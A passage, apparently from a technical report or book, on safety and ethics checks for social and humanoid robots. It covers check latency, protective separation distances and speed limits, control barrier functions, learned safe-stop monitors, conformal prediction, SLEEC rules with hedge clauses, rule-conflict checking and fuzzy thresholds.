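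If each prompt after a refusal adds 0.3 to a child's distress and a therapist has set the limit at 1, a checker that tests four prompts separately will approve them all, although together they add 1.2. Some harmful combinations can't be measured with a running total. For example, a robot might lead a child to a quiet room, close the door for privacy and ask a nurse not to interrupt. Each step is ordinary, but if the child is upset, together they keep away the nurse who could help.

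The checker can catch the repeated prompts if it keeps a record of what the robot has already done. To catch the plan with the closed door, it has to evaluate the likely result of the whole sequence before the robot starts.

It also helps if the checker can tell the planner what to change. *Towards Contrastive Explanations* and a later paper, *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), describe ways of generating reasons from the formulas. In the later paper's example, the second and third actions of a three-step plan are bad. Either one explains why the plan fails, but the planner has to avoid both to make it permissible. In the example of the four prompts, no single action is at fault. Removing any one prompt reduces the total to 0.9, so the checker should give the planner the total and the limit.

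### How far a person walks during a check

People keep moving while the software checks an action. A person walking briskly towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 metres for each second the check takes.

| Check | Time | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check in SLEEC@run.time, on average | 76 ms | 12 cm |
| One cycle of the 2014 consequence engine | 0.5 s | 80 cm |
| One cycle of the ethical layer on NAO | about 1 s | 1.6 m |
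| Call to a large language model (assumed time) | 2 s | 3.2 m |

These times measure slightly different things. De Sanctis and colleagues timed how long a command took to arrive after a simulated change in conditions, so their 76 ms excludes real sensing and movement. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 ms of that, and processing and passing messages between programs took most of the rest. The consequence engine simulated about 30 candidate actions in its half second, or roughly 17 ms each. At that rate, a robot could test three candidates in 50 ms, which is one reason the later designs consider only a few.

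A system that works in cycles can react more slowly than the table suggests. If the person sets off just after the robot reads its sensors, the current cycle will finish with old data, and only the next one will account for the movement. For the consequence engine, the delay could reach a full second, during which the person could walk 1.6 metres.

To avoid a collision, the robot must finish the check and stop before the person reaches it. If the check takes *t* seconds, stopping takes *s* seconds and the person walks at speed *v*, the robot must begin the check while the person is at least *v*(*t* + *s*) away. With an assumed stopping time of 0.2 seconds, this minimum distance is 44 centimetres for the rule check, 1.1 metres for the simulation and 3.5 metres for the model call.

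In the NAO experiments, the robot stopped when it came within 0.5 metres of the other robot. The robot standing in for the human walked at no more than 0.03 metres per second and covered only 3 centimetres in each cycle of the ethical layer, so the layer had plenty of time. A real person moving at 1.6 metres per second would cross the half metre in 0.31 seconds, which is long enough for the rule check to finish but not the simulation.

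Even 76 ms can be too long. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second would cross the 30 centimetres between child and robot in DREAM in 0.19 seconds. With the same stopping time, even an instant check would not prevent contact. The robot would have to move slowly and gently enough for contact to be harmless, or begin to stop when the child leaned forward.

Designers put fast, simple checks below slower, more complex ones. Tests of distance, speed and force belong next to the motors, where a safety filter can adjust each motion command. Stored rules can run above them, followed by simulations of whole tasks, and a language model can examine sentences and plans before the robot needs them. The slow checks can start early because their results usually stay valid for longer. A joke that would humiliate a child now will still do so in two seconds, but the distance between the robot and the child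 may be very different by then. The robot can therefore check the next step while it carries out the current one.

An early approval can go out of date. If a model approves a joke and the child then starts to cry, the robot should not tell the joke. The robot can store each approval with the conditions it depends on, such as "the child is calm", and the fast rule check can retest those conditions just before the robot speaks.

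## Checking technical limits of body, distance and competence

The fast checks next to the motors mostly compare a number with a threshold. The easiest numbers to obtain describe the robot's own body, and a small humanoid such as NAO monitors many of them without involving the software that chooses its actions.

### Joints, heat, battery and balance

Every joint has a smallest and a largest angle, and software can test in advance whether a gesture keeps each joint within its range. But an arm whose joints are all within range can still hit the robot's own chest. The NAO robot has a reflex that alters the arm's path in such cases. According to *Self-collision avoidance*, a page from an older edition of the robot's manual, the reflex works only for commands that specify joint angles, not for those that specify where the hand should go. A pointing gesture defined by its target could therefore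 bypass the reflex.

The limit on a motor's torque, or turning force, depends on how long the motor must produce it. Maxtronics, the French company that sells the NAO robot, rates the knee motor in its *NAO V6 Datasheet* (2025) at 65 millinewton metres when it stalls but at no more than 17.8 in continuous use. After the gears, and ignoring friction, that is about 8.5 newton metres briefly and 2.3 continuously. Whether NAO can hold a crouch therefore depends partly on how long it has already been crouching, and the motor's temperature is a convenient measure of that.

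*Sensor Msgs*, the documentation of an interface to NAO's sensors, defines four temperature levels for each joint. At "hot", the robot starts to reduce the joint's stiffness, the strength with which the motor holds its position. At "very hot", the reduction exceeds 30%, and at "critically hot", the stiffness is zero. According to Maxtronics' *Diagnosis effect*, a very hot arm moves to a safe posture and goes limp while the rest of the robot keeps working; a very hot leg sends the whole robot into a resting posture, and it will not stand up again until the error disappears. Maxtronics' *NAOqi API & SDKs* lists the rest for hot legs as new in version 2.8 of the software.

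These reflexes protect the motors but do not change the plan. After an arm goes limp, the deliberative level could keep proposing the "fly" gesture, and the child would wait for a movement that never came. An oversight component can prevent this by checking the joint's status before approving the gesture.

NAO also tests its own parts. In Maxtronics' *ALDiagnosis*, a passive test runs all the time and checks whether each electronic board still responds. An active test runs when the robot wakes up and compares the position each motor should have reached with the position its sensor measures. It also checks whether the camera's data change, since a frozen camera still delivers a clear picture.

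A robot needs to check its battery before a session starts. Maxtronics lists NAO's running time as 60 minutes in active use and 90 minutes in normal use. A NAO with 40% charge has about 24 minutes of active use left, so it should not begin a half-hour session.

To detect a fall, NAO compares its centre of mass with its support polygon, the area of floor that its feet enclose. When the centre of mass moves outside this area, the fall reflex in Maxtronics' *Fall manager* takes priority over every other movement. The robot moves its arms and pelvis into a protective position that depends on the direction of the fall, then releases its joints to cushion the impact. The reflex is active only when the robot is standing with at least one foot on the ground, so it does not protect a robot that a child has picked up and dropped.

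A check can also fail because the sensor it depends on fails. If NAO's inertial sensor stops responding, the software disables the fall reflex, so the robot no longer protects itself when it falls. Pepper, a larger robot on wheels that shares much of NAO's software, handles a failed laser or sonar more cautiously. It can still move, but it behaves as if that sensor permanently detected an obstacle.

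### Distance, speed and force

The distance a person walks while the robot checks and stops is only part of the space the robot needs to avoid a collision. The robot also moves during that time, and its sensors make errors. Industrial robot standards combine these quantities in the protective separation distance, which *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes as:

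S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table applies the formula to an invented case. A person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.48 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers while it reacts | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
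| S_s | Distance the robot covers while it brakes | 0.05 m |
| C | Distance a hand or body can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m together with Z_d and Z_r |
| Z_d, Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | included above |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 0.68 m |

The required distance depends most on how fast the person is assumed to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* gives a distance of 0.35 metres for an industrial arm moving at up to 0.3 metres per second and a person moving at 0.8. If the person moved at 1.6 metres per second, the same arm would need 0.53 metres. Engineers who follow ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective equipment, must assume 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains.

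The other terms change as the robot ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer, the brakes become weaker and the uncertainty allowance grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises by 0.956 metres to about 2.86 metres, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase. A measured distance of 2 metres, which was just enough when the robot was new, is now 0.86 metres too short. An oversight component that still uses the factory values would not detect this.

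Robots for the public often use simpler rules. *External-collision avoidance*, another page from the older manual, lists the distance at which Pepper stops in front of an obstacle. It is 0.30 metres at the default speed of 0.35 metres per second and 0.40 metres at 0.5 metres per second. These distances depend on how fast Pepper moves but not on how fast the person does. In the worked example, the person's movement alone takes up 0.48 metres, which is more than either distance. Pepper's rule is good enough for walls and for people who stand still, but not for a child running towards the robot.

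*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot works at normal speed when the warning field is empty, slows linearly as a person moves through it towards the protective field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. If the two boundaries were at 0.68 and 1.48 metres, the robot would move at half speed when a person was 1.08 metres away.

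Engineers can also turn the formula around and calculate the fastest speed that is safe at a given distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does this as follows:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a_s T_r)² + 2a_s(S − C)) − a_s T_r − v_h

Here S is the current distance, v_h the person's speed, a_s the robot's braking deceleration, T_r its reaction time, and C the margin for errors. With the values from the table, the robot may move at 0.5 metres per second when the person is 0.68 metres away, at 0.3 when the distance is 0.50 metres, and at 0.05 when it is 0.30 metres. If the formula uses the speed of a reaching hand, 2.0 metres per second, the permitted speed at DREAM's distance of 30 centimetres is zero, so a robot under this rule could not have raised an arm to say "Do like me!".

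A robot that hands someone a toy has to come closer still, since at the moment of the handover the distance is zero. For such tasks, the standards permit contact but limit how hard it can be. The method is called power and force limiting, and it also leads to a maximum speed:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

F_max is the largest acceptable force, k the stiffness of the contact, and m_r and m_h the moving masses of the robot and of the body part it hits. If the force limit is 50 newtons, the stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre and both masses are 2 kilograms, the robot may move at up to 0.5 metres per second. If its arm had a moving mass of 8 kilograms, the limit would fall to about 0.4 metres per second. Light robots can therefore work near people at useful speeds, which is one advantage of NAO's total weight of under 5.5 kilograms.

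Choosing F_max is the difficult part. Feng and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, lists limits on force, pressure and energy for the human body. A designer would still have to find out whether those values suit a small child, or a hand that is already holding the toy.

### Safety filters

A safety filter applies such limits continuously. It receives the motion command that the robot has planned and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot within a set of safe states. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. For a distance limit, *h* can be the current distance *d* minus the minimum distance *d*_min. The filter accepts a command only if it satisfies one condition:

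dh/dt ≥ −γh

The robot may reduce its remaining margin no faster than the gain γ times that margin, so a higher gain lets it slow down later. Suppose the minimum distance is 0.5 metres, the gain is 1 per second and a person is standing still 0.8 metres away. The margin is 0.3 metres, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.3 metres per second. If the planned speed is 0.5, the filter cuts it to 0.3. It leaves a planned speed of 0.2 unchanged, as well as a movement that keeps the distance constant.

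If the robot keeps approaching, the margin shrinks from 30 centimetres to 11 after one second and 4 after two. In theory the robot gets ever closer to the boundary but never crosses it. With a gain of 2, the filter would allow 0.6 metres per second at the start, so it would not alter the original command.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the same condition requires the robot to retreat at 1.3. A small robot cannot move that fast, so no permitted command exists. A filter based on the current distance can react too late to avoid this. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore bases *h* on the smallest distance the two would reach while the robot braked, given both their speeds. The filter then begins to slow the robot before the current distance looks dangerous.

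Another weakness of filters is that they change a robot's movement but not its goal. If the planner sets a position 0.4 metres from a child and the filter enforces a minimum of 0.5, the robot will creep towards the boundary until the goal changes. The filter should report the conflict so that the planner can choose a different position.

### Robots that cannot simply stop

These calculations assume that the robot can stop. An industrial arm stops when someone presses the emergency button and cuts its power. A humanoid needs power to keep its balance, so cutting the power makes it collapse, possibly onto the person the emergency stop was meant to protect (CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains the problem for a general audience). The robot has to move to a stable posture first, which it may be unable to do if, for example, it is holding an object or standing on a slippery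 floor.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety* shows how this affects the separation distance. The time a humanoid needs to stop depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride, so engineers can only use the longest time they have measured. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which adds its speed to theirs. The resulting distance is an uncertified worst-case estimate.

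A robot can instead keep estimating whether it could stop safely at that moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to make this estimate for the Unitree G1, a humanoid a little over four feet tall. The robot's task was to carry an object from a conveyor cart to another place and put it down. They took states from such runs, started an emergency stop from each one in simulation, and recorded whether the robot reached a stable standing posture without falling or hitting anything. Most states are easy to classify, so the method takes more samples where the network makes its worst errors. Trained on about 7,300 samples chosen this way, the network detected 87.9% of unsafe states in simulation, compared with 78.3% for a network trained on about 7,200 evenly spaced samples.

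In five new runs with the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but raised false alarms in 30% of the safe ones. A warehouse operator might accept that many false alarms, but a therapist probably wouldn't. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In simulation, the strictest setting caught 99.4% of unsafe states but misjudged 38% of safe ones, while the loosest caught 82% and misjudged only about 1%.

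Sun and colleagues argue that a detection rate above 99% meets the requirements of Safety Integrity Level 2, one of the reliability grades in industrial safety, but the evidence is weaker than that because the figure comes from simulation and from the strictest setting. When they extended the simulated range to higher friction, the network recognised only 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%. A robot whose feet grip the floor may tip over when it brakes, instead of sliding a little and staying upright. A new carpet in a therapy room could therefore invalidate a monitor that worked well on the old floor.

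*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) uses two estimators of whether a robot can stop. One learns from the outcomes of earlier attempts to stop, and the other from an analysis of which physical states the robot can recover from. The robot attempts to stop only if both indicate that it can, and otherwise it lets itself fall with its joints damped. Requiring agreement protects against an error in one estimator, but not against a condition that neither has encountered.

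### Where the standards stand

The separation formula has a firmer legal and technical position in industry than it had in 2016, when it was part of the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates that specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the formulas are in a normative annex, which a manufacturer must follow to comply. The procedure for measuring contact forces is in an informative annex, which only gives guidance.

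Social robots fall mostly under ISO 13482, a standard for service robots in personal and commercial use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in 2014. The final draft of a second edition was registered for formal approval on 24 July 2025, according to *ISO/FDIS 13482*, a catalogue entry from Albania's standards body, DPS. ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots but is not intended for medical applications, so whether it would apply to a therapy robot like DREAM's depends on whether the robot counts as medical.

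A separate standard for humanoids is further away. ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need power to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It was at the committee draft stage in June 2026. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation association A3, said the aim was to publish it in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not apply to a humanoid in a school or a living room.

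### Limits of competence

A robot can be physically able to perform an action but lack the competence to do it well. The simplest competence checks compare what a task requires with a list of the robot's capabilities. For example, NAO's 2025 datasheet lists the languages in which the robot can recognise speech. Before a session, the software could check whether the child's language is on that list and warn the therapist if it is not.

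Many sensors also work only under known conditions. Esteban and colleagues list several for DREAM. The software could estimate a child's gaze only if the child faced the table within a 120-degree range, and it could locate sounds only within 50 degrees to either side. Object tracking required a plain background such as a white table, and tracking of the child's joints became unreliable when bodies overlapped. An oversight component can test most of these conditions directly. If the child has turned too far away, the correct output is "gaze unknown" rather than "the child is not looking at the robot".

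NAO's sonar also has a limited range, detecting objects only between 0.20 and 0.80 metres away. A person approaching at 1.6 metres per second would come within range only 0.075 seconds before reaching the 0.68 metres required in the worked example. If wear or dirt added 15 centimetres to the required distance, the sonar would detect the person too late. Both of its transmitters face forward, so it would not detect someone approaching from behind.

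Some faulty sensor readings look valid. According to Maxtronics' *Known issues*, the touch sensors on NAO's hands can report a touch when the robot's own fingers or wrist move. The company advises developers to accept a touch only if at least two sensors register it. This reduces false readings but also makes the robot less sensitive to a light touch from one finger.

A classifier's confidence score, like those DREAM's developers dropped, is the equivalent of a sensor's working range. A robot cannot decide when to act from the score alone, because a classifier that gives a score of 0.9 may be right far less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns scores into a rule with a known error rate, whatever the quality of the scores.

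Suppose a child points at a shelf and says "that one". The robot's software gives the ball a score of 0.55, the drum 0.35 and the puzzle 0.10. The robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30, so the ball and the drum remain. Because more than one option remains, the robot asks "The ball or the drum?" instead of fetching the ball. If the scores had been 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the ball would have remained, and the robot would have fetched it without asking.

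The designers set the threshold from past cases. They collect, say, 99 earlier requests for which a person recorded the object the child really wanted, and sort the scores that the software gave to these correct objects from lowest to highest. For an error rate of at most 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, here 0.30. If the next request is of the same kind as the earlier ones, the score of its correct object is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the robot keeps the correct object at least 90% of the time.

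This is a stronger guarantee than a raw score provides, but it has limits:

- It holds on average over many requests. The robot could be right with nearly every child and wrong with one child whose gestures are unusual.
- It depends on the new requests resembling the old ones. A threshold from adults' gestures guarantees nothing for four-year-olds.
- It applies to one decision at a time. Over ten independent requests at 90% each, the chance that the correct object remains every time is only about 35%.
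- A lower error rate means more questions. To get down to 1%, the designers would have to use the lowest of the 99 scores as the threshold, and far more options would remain.

Sun and colleagues borrow one step from conformal prediction, ranking the network's past errors, to decide where to collect more data. They choose the warning threshold by trial, so their monitor lacks conformal prediction's statistical guarantee, and its error rates come from their tests.

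### Why technical limits are easier to write down

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, define physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its surroundings. "Closer than 0.5 metres" describes such a subset exactly. Engineers can then prove that a controller keeps the robot out of this subset, or measure how often it fails. Sinha and colleagues credit decades of progress in robot safety to this simple formulation. They contrast it with semantic safety, which depends on what things mean. Handing someone an uncut blueberry is safe for an adult and dangerous for a one-year-old, although the robot may move the same way in both cases.

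Research has mostly addressed physical safety, which is the easier problem. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on it, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions.

A clear formula doesn't make the check complete. Feng and colleagues point out that a filter for harmful language cannot determine whether an action is physically possible or safe. Physical checks, in turn, cannot determine whether an action is harmful in other ways. A distance check would approve a robot that carried a sharp knife past a child at exactly the permitted distance. Sinha and colleagues add that a robot can stay within every physical limit and still feel unsafe, for instance because people cannot tell where it is about to move.

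The thresholds also contain human judgements that are not visible in the numbers, such as how fast a person is assumed to walk (1.6 metres per second), how much force on a hand is acceptable, and whether a robot that misunderstands one request in ten is good enough. An error rate of 10% would make a child a little impatient with a robot that fetches toys, but a robot that has to recognise when a child wants to stop would miss one refusal in ten.

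## Writing ethical limits as rules that a running robot can apply

Before a program can test an ethical limit such as "respect the patient's wishes", people have to work out what that limit requires of a particular robot. One method for doing this produces SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements in the form "when X do Y, unless Z". The "unless" part, called the hedge clause, replaces the default response in stated circumstances. SLEEC@run.time, the wrapper that De Sanctis and colleagues built for a rehabilitation robot, applies such rules while the robot is running.

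### From a principle to a rule

Beverley Townsend of York Law School and her colleagues published a method for writing such rules in 2022. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, summarise it as a loop in which philosophers, lawyers and people who know the field identify the relevant principles, list what the robot can do and write a preliminary rule. They then look for conflicts and refine the rule until none remain.

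It is difficult to turn a principle into something a robot can detect or do. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use proxies to do this. Their example is ALMI, a home robot that helps people with mild impairments to cook and calls for help after a fall. No sensor detects autonomy, but the robot can ask a person who has fallen whether to call someone, recognise the answer, and treat assent as the proxy for autonomy.

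The robot's capabilities also affect which principles matter. A camera makes privacy a concern, and a robot that can recognise a fall needs a way to call for help. If a team cannot find a workable combination of capabilities and rules, Calinescu and colleagues recommend stopping the project.

De Sanctis and colleagues used the method for a humanoid that guides people with diabetes through exercise and meals. The robot can count repetitions with its camera, read the patient's smartwatch, speak, show exercises on a tablet and alert staff. Their rule S2 starts from beneficence, the principle of doing good: if the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. Three hedge clauses follow:

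1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to go on.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it tells the patient that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

Each clause has its own justification. Encouraging the patient still serves beneficence, the question on the screen puts the patient's autonomy and dignity ahead of the training result, and calling the nurse serves non-maleficence, the principle of avoiding harm.

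The full set has nine rules. Some apply only at the start of training, during training or at mealtimes. Others apply at any time, including one that lets a patient with low glucose have an approved snack between meals.

Two of the authors then interviewed four experts individually, revising the rules as they went. The experts mostly found the rules correct but also made substantive changes. One proposed a new rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of tiredness while exercising, unless they prefer to exercise in silence.

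The experts disagreed about rule S3, under which the robot shares a patient's data on request unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised. De Sanctis and colleagues had linked this exception to autonomy. Two experts thought it protected autonomy, but another objected that it was a legal requirement and did not promote autonomy. De Sanctis and colleagues sided with the objector. The robot refuses the same requests either way, but the reason for the rule would matter if someone later had to weigh S3 against another rule, because a team may treat a legal duty as fixed and a patient's preference as negotiable.

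All four experts were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules, so they were well qualified to judge whether the rules were clear and well formed. A nurse or a patient might have noticed different problems, such as encouragement that feels like pressure to someone who is already tired.

### Looking for faults in a set of rules

A rule that is reasonable alone can cause problems when combined with others. Experts write the rules in a small formal language, close to English, so that software can search for these problems. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues developed the language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred "unless" to the programmer's "if-then-else" because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read (*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*,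 2025).

The language has events, which happen at a moment, such as a fall, and measures, which the robot can look up at any time, such as whether a person is nearby. It assumes that the value of a measure is always available immediately. That is a strong assumption for something like distress, which Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to infer from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice.

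*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that looks for four kinds of fault. The examples below use the paper's rules for a care robot.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot cannot obey all the rules | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes |
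| Redundancy | Other rules already require the same thing | The robot must signal at once and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal, so a 30-minute rule adds nothing |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the robot should do | After a fall the robot must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it cannot stay for 30 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something the robot should not do | The robot must start dressing the patient unless the curtains are open, but nothing forbids it to dress the patient with the curtains open |

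The tool translates the rules into logic and searches for possible histories, which are sequences of events and sensor readings with their times. To test whether a rule is redundant, it looks for a history that satisfies all the other rules but breaks this one. If none exists, the rule is redundant. To find a gap, it looks for a history that satisfies every rule but still contains the unwanted behaviour. Any such history also shows the experts how the behaviour could happen.

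Some rules conflict only in particular circumstances. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the robot ALMI must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a person falls and does not assent to a call, ALMI must not call support for the next four minutes. Suppose someone falls at 10:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 10:01. ALMI must call by 10:03 but may not call before 10:04.

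Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict but weakens the refusal in every fall without a fire, because after one minute the rules no longer stop the robot from calling. An exception for smoke alarms would protect the refusal better, and their later account of how the robot applies the rules does give the alarm priority.

The same rule was also too strict. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never have called help for the person who needed it most. Calinescu and colleagues limited the ban to responsive people. To apply the revised rule, the robot must also be able to check whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether they answer.

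Finding a conflict between rules does not resolve it. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of check to a network of body sensors that monitors patients. If a patient withdrew consent to full monitoring while the system was tracking them outdoors, one rule required the tracking to continue and another forbade it, so the controller got stuck. Silva Junior and colleagues want people to negotiate such cases. They treat some limits, such as safety, as fixed, and allow trade-offs between others, such as privacy and autonomy.

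Feng and colleagues tried their tool on nine systems, including care robots, a forest drone and a hospital triage system. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, which contained 62 faults, about one for every four rules. All eight also co-wrote the paper, though none had worked on the tool. They had missed these faults when they reviewed and agreed on the rules by hand.

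The search does not cover every type of conflict that depends on circumstances, and it finds gaps only for concerns that somebody has written down. If nobody lists "the robot dresses a patient with the curtains open" as a concern, the tool will not look for it.

The output of rule-checking tools can also be hard to read. Another tool compares pairs of rules and reports a fault as a sequence of events and clock ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a language model that helps people without technical training interpret these sequences.

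### How SLEEC@run.time applies a rule

SLEEC@run.time runs the rules in the monitoring loop that the wrapper forms around the robot. The monitor's condition processor translates sensor data into the terms of the rules, so 6 repetitions out of 10 becomes "fewer repetitions than expected". The enforcer passes the changed conditions to a rule engine, which evaluates all the rules at the same time and returns obligations, the responses that the rules require. The executor then translates an obligation, such as encouraging the patient, into tasks, such as speaking a sentence, that replace whatever the robot had planned.

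The rule engine runs the rules as an abstract state machine, which formally models a program as a set of if-then updates. De Sanctis and colleagues can check this model before they use it. For example, they state that the rules must never require the robot to open and close a door at the same time, and the software searches for a situation that breaks this condition. Experts can also upload a new version of the rules while the robot is running.

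### Working through rule S2

For a rule with three hedge clauses, the translation that De Sanctis and colleagues use produces four lines of logic. C0 is the condition of the default rule, C1 to C3 are the conditions of the hedge clauses in order, and O0 to O3 are the matching obligations:

C0 ∧ ¬C1 → O0

C0 ∧ C1 ∧ ¬C2 → O1

C0 ∧ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ ¬C3 → O2

C0 ∧ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 → O3

In S2, C0 means that the patient is not exercising during training time. The other three conditions can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations.

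| Fewer repetitions than expected (C1) | Already encouraged (C2) | Physical problem (C3) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Shows the next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Encourages the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks the patient on its screen |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

If a patient completes all ten repetitions but hurts a knee on the last one, C1 is false, so the first line applies and the robot shows the next exercise. It never checks for a physical problem, because that clause is nested inside the two before it. A patient who stops early because of the pain gets encouragement first. Of the four combinations of conditions that include a physical problem, only one leads to the nurse.

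De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would respond in proportion. It asks about physical problems only after encouragement, which is meant to distinguish a lack of motivation from pain without interrupting sessions unnecessarily. The robot's ordinary mission software still handles severe physical problems.

That division makes sense when a patient collapses, because an emergency response should not wait for a hedge clause. It works less well for a sore knee, because someone has to decide which problems are severe, and another exercise can worsen even those that are not. Obligations also replace the robot's own plans, so an obligation to show the next exercise could displace a plan to stop the session unless engineers add an exception.

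The result also depends on how one reads a chain of "unless" clauses. Troquard and colleagues place each clause inside the one before it, which is the reading in the table. They mention in a footnote that one could also group them so that each new clause overrides everything before it. Calinescu and colleagues use a reading of that kind, in which the outermost condition that holds determines the response. Under their reading, the patient with the hurt knee gets a nurse.

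In the standard example in this literature, a robot must open the curtains on request, unless the patient is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the patient is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Both readings give the same response here for every combination of dress and distress. A team could therefore test its software on this example, find no error and still get the wrong behaviour for S2.

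The other reading would not fix S2 either. A patient who needed encouragement and then completed the set would see a question on the screen when the next exercise was due, because "already encouraged" would override "did enough repetitions". A safer solution is to write a separate rule for physical problems and apply S2 only to patients who have none. Feng and colleagues' tool could find the original gap if someone entered "the robot shows an exercise to a patient with a physical problem" as a concern.

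Other rules in the set have the same structure. In S1, which covers the start of training, the clause about a warm room is nested inside the clause about privacy, so the robot considers the temperature only if the patient cares about privacy. For other patients, it starts the session no matter how hot the room is.

### How "too warm" became 26 °C

The clause in S1 concerns a room that is "too warm", and the program needs a number to apply it. The code treats a room as too warm at 26 °C or above. The programmer's comment on that line is "Above 26 Celsius", which would exclude a room at exactly 26 °C.

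The disagreement over a single reading is trivial, but the choice of 26 °C as the limit matters. If a patient wants privacy, the robot closes the door and starts the session at 25.9 °C, but at 26 °C the rule is supposed to make it ask whether the door can stay open. A thermometer that reads half a degree low would change the outcome at 26 °C. The patient's age or medication might also matter, but the condition includes neither. The published rule gives the limit only in words, and the exact value is in the code, where a lawyer or ethicist is less likely to look.

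Fuzzy logic is one way to avoid sharp thresholds. It lets a statement be partly true, to a degree between 0 and 1. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies it to the curtain rule, where the vague words are "undressed" and "highly distressed".

The patient gives each type of clothing a score. In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a dress 1, and the patient counts as dressed at a total of 0.8 or more. A top and trousers are enough, at 0.9, but a top alone is not. In another example, a sock and a hat total only 0.23. The limit is still sharp, but the person whose privacy is at stake sets it.

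For distress, the software uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It works out how well each reading fits labels such as "medium" or "high" and applies rules that combine the labels. A rule counts only as much as its worst-fitting reading, and its conclusion is low distress (0.2), medium distress (0.5) or high distress (0.8). The final score is the weighted average:

D = Σ(wᵢ × Dᵢ) / Σwᵢ

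Suppose the patient's readings fit a rule for high distress with a weight of 0.45 and a rule for medium distress with a weight of 0.55. The score is (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.5) / 1 = 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi's own example has the same score, but they do not give the weights, so I invented these. Their cut-off is 0.6, so the robot treats the patient as highly distressed and opens the curtains. With these weights, it does so even though the rule for medium distress fits better.

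With fuzzy scoring, a small error in one reading shifts the score only a little, whereas a simple test such as "heart rate above 120" can flip from false to true. But the robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed, so it still has to compare the final score with a threshold. A score of 0.60 keeps them closed and 0.61 opens them. Near the threshold, a margin like the one that stopped Vanderelst and Winfield's robot from switching back and forth would help.

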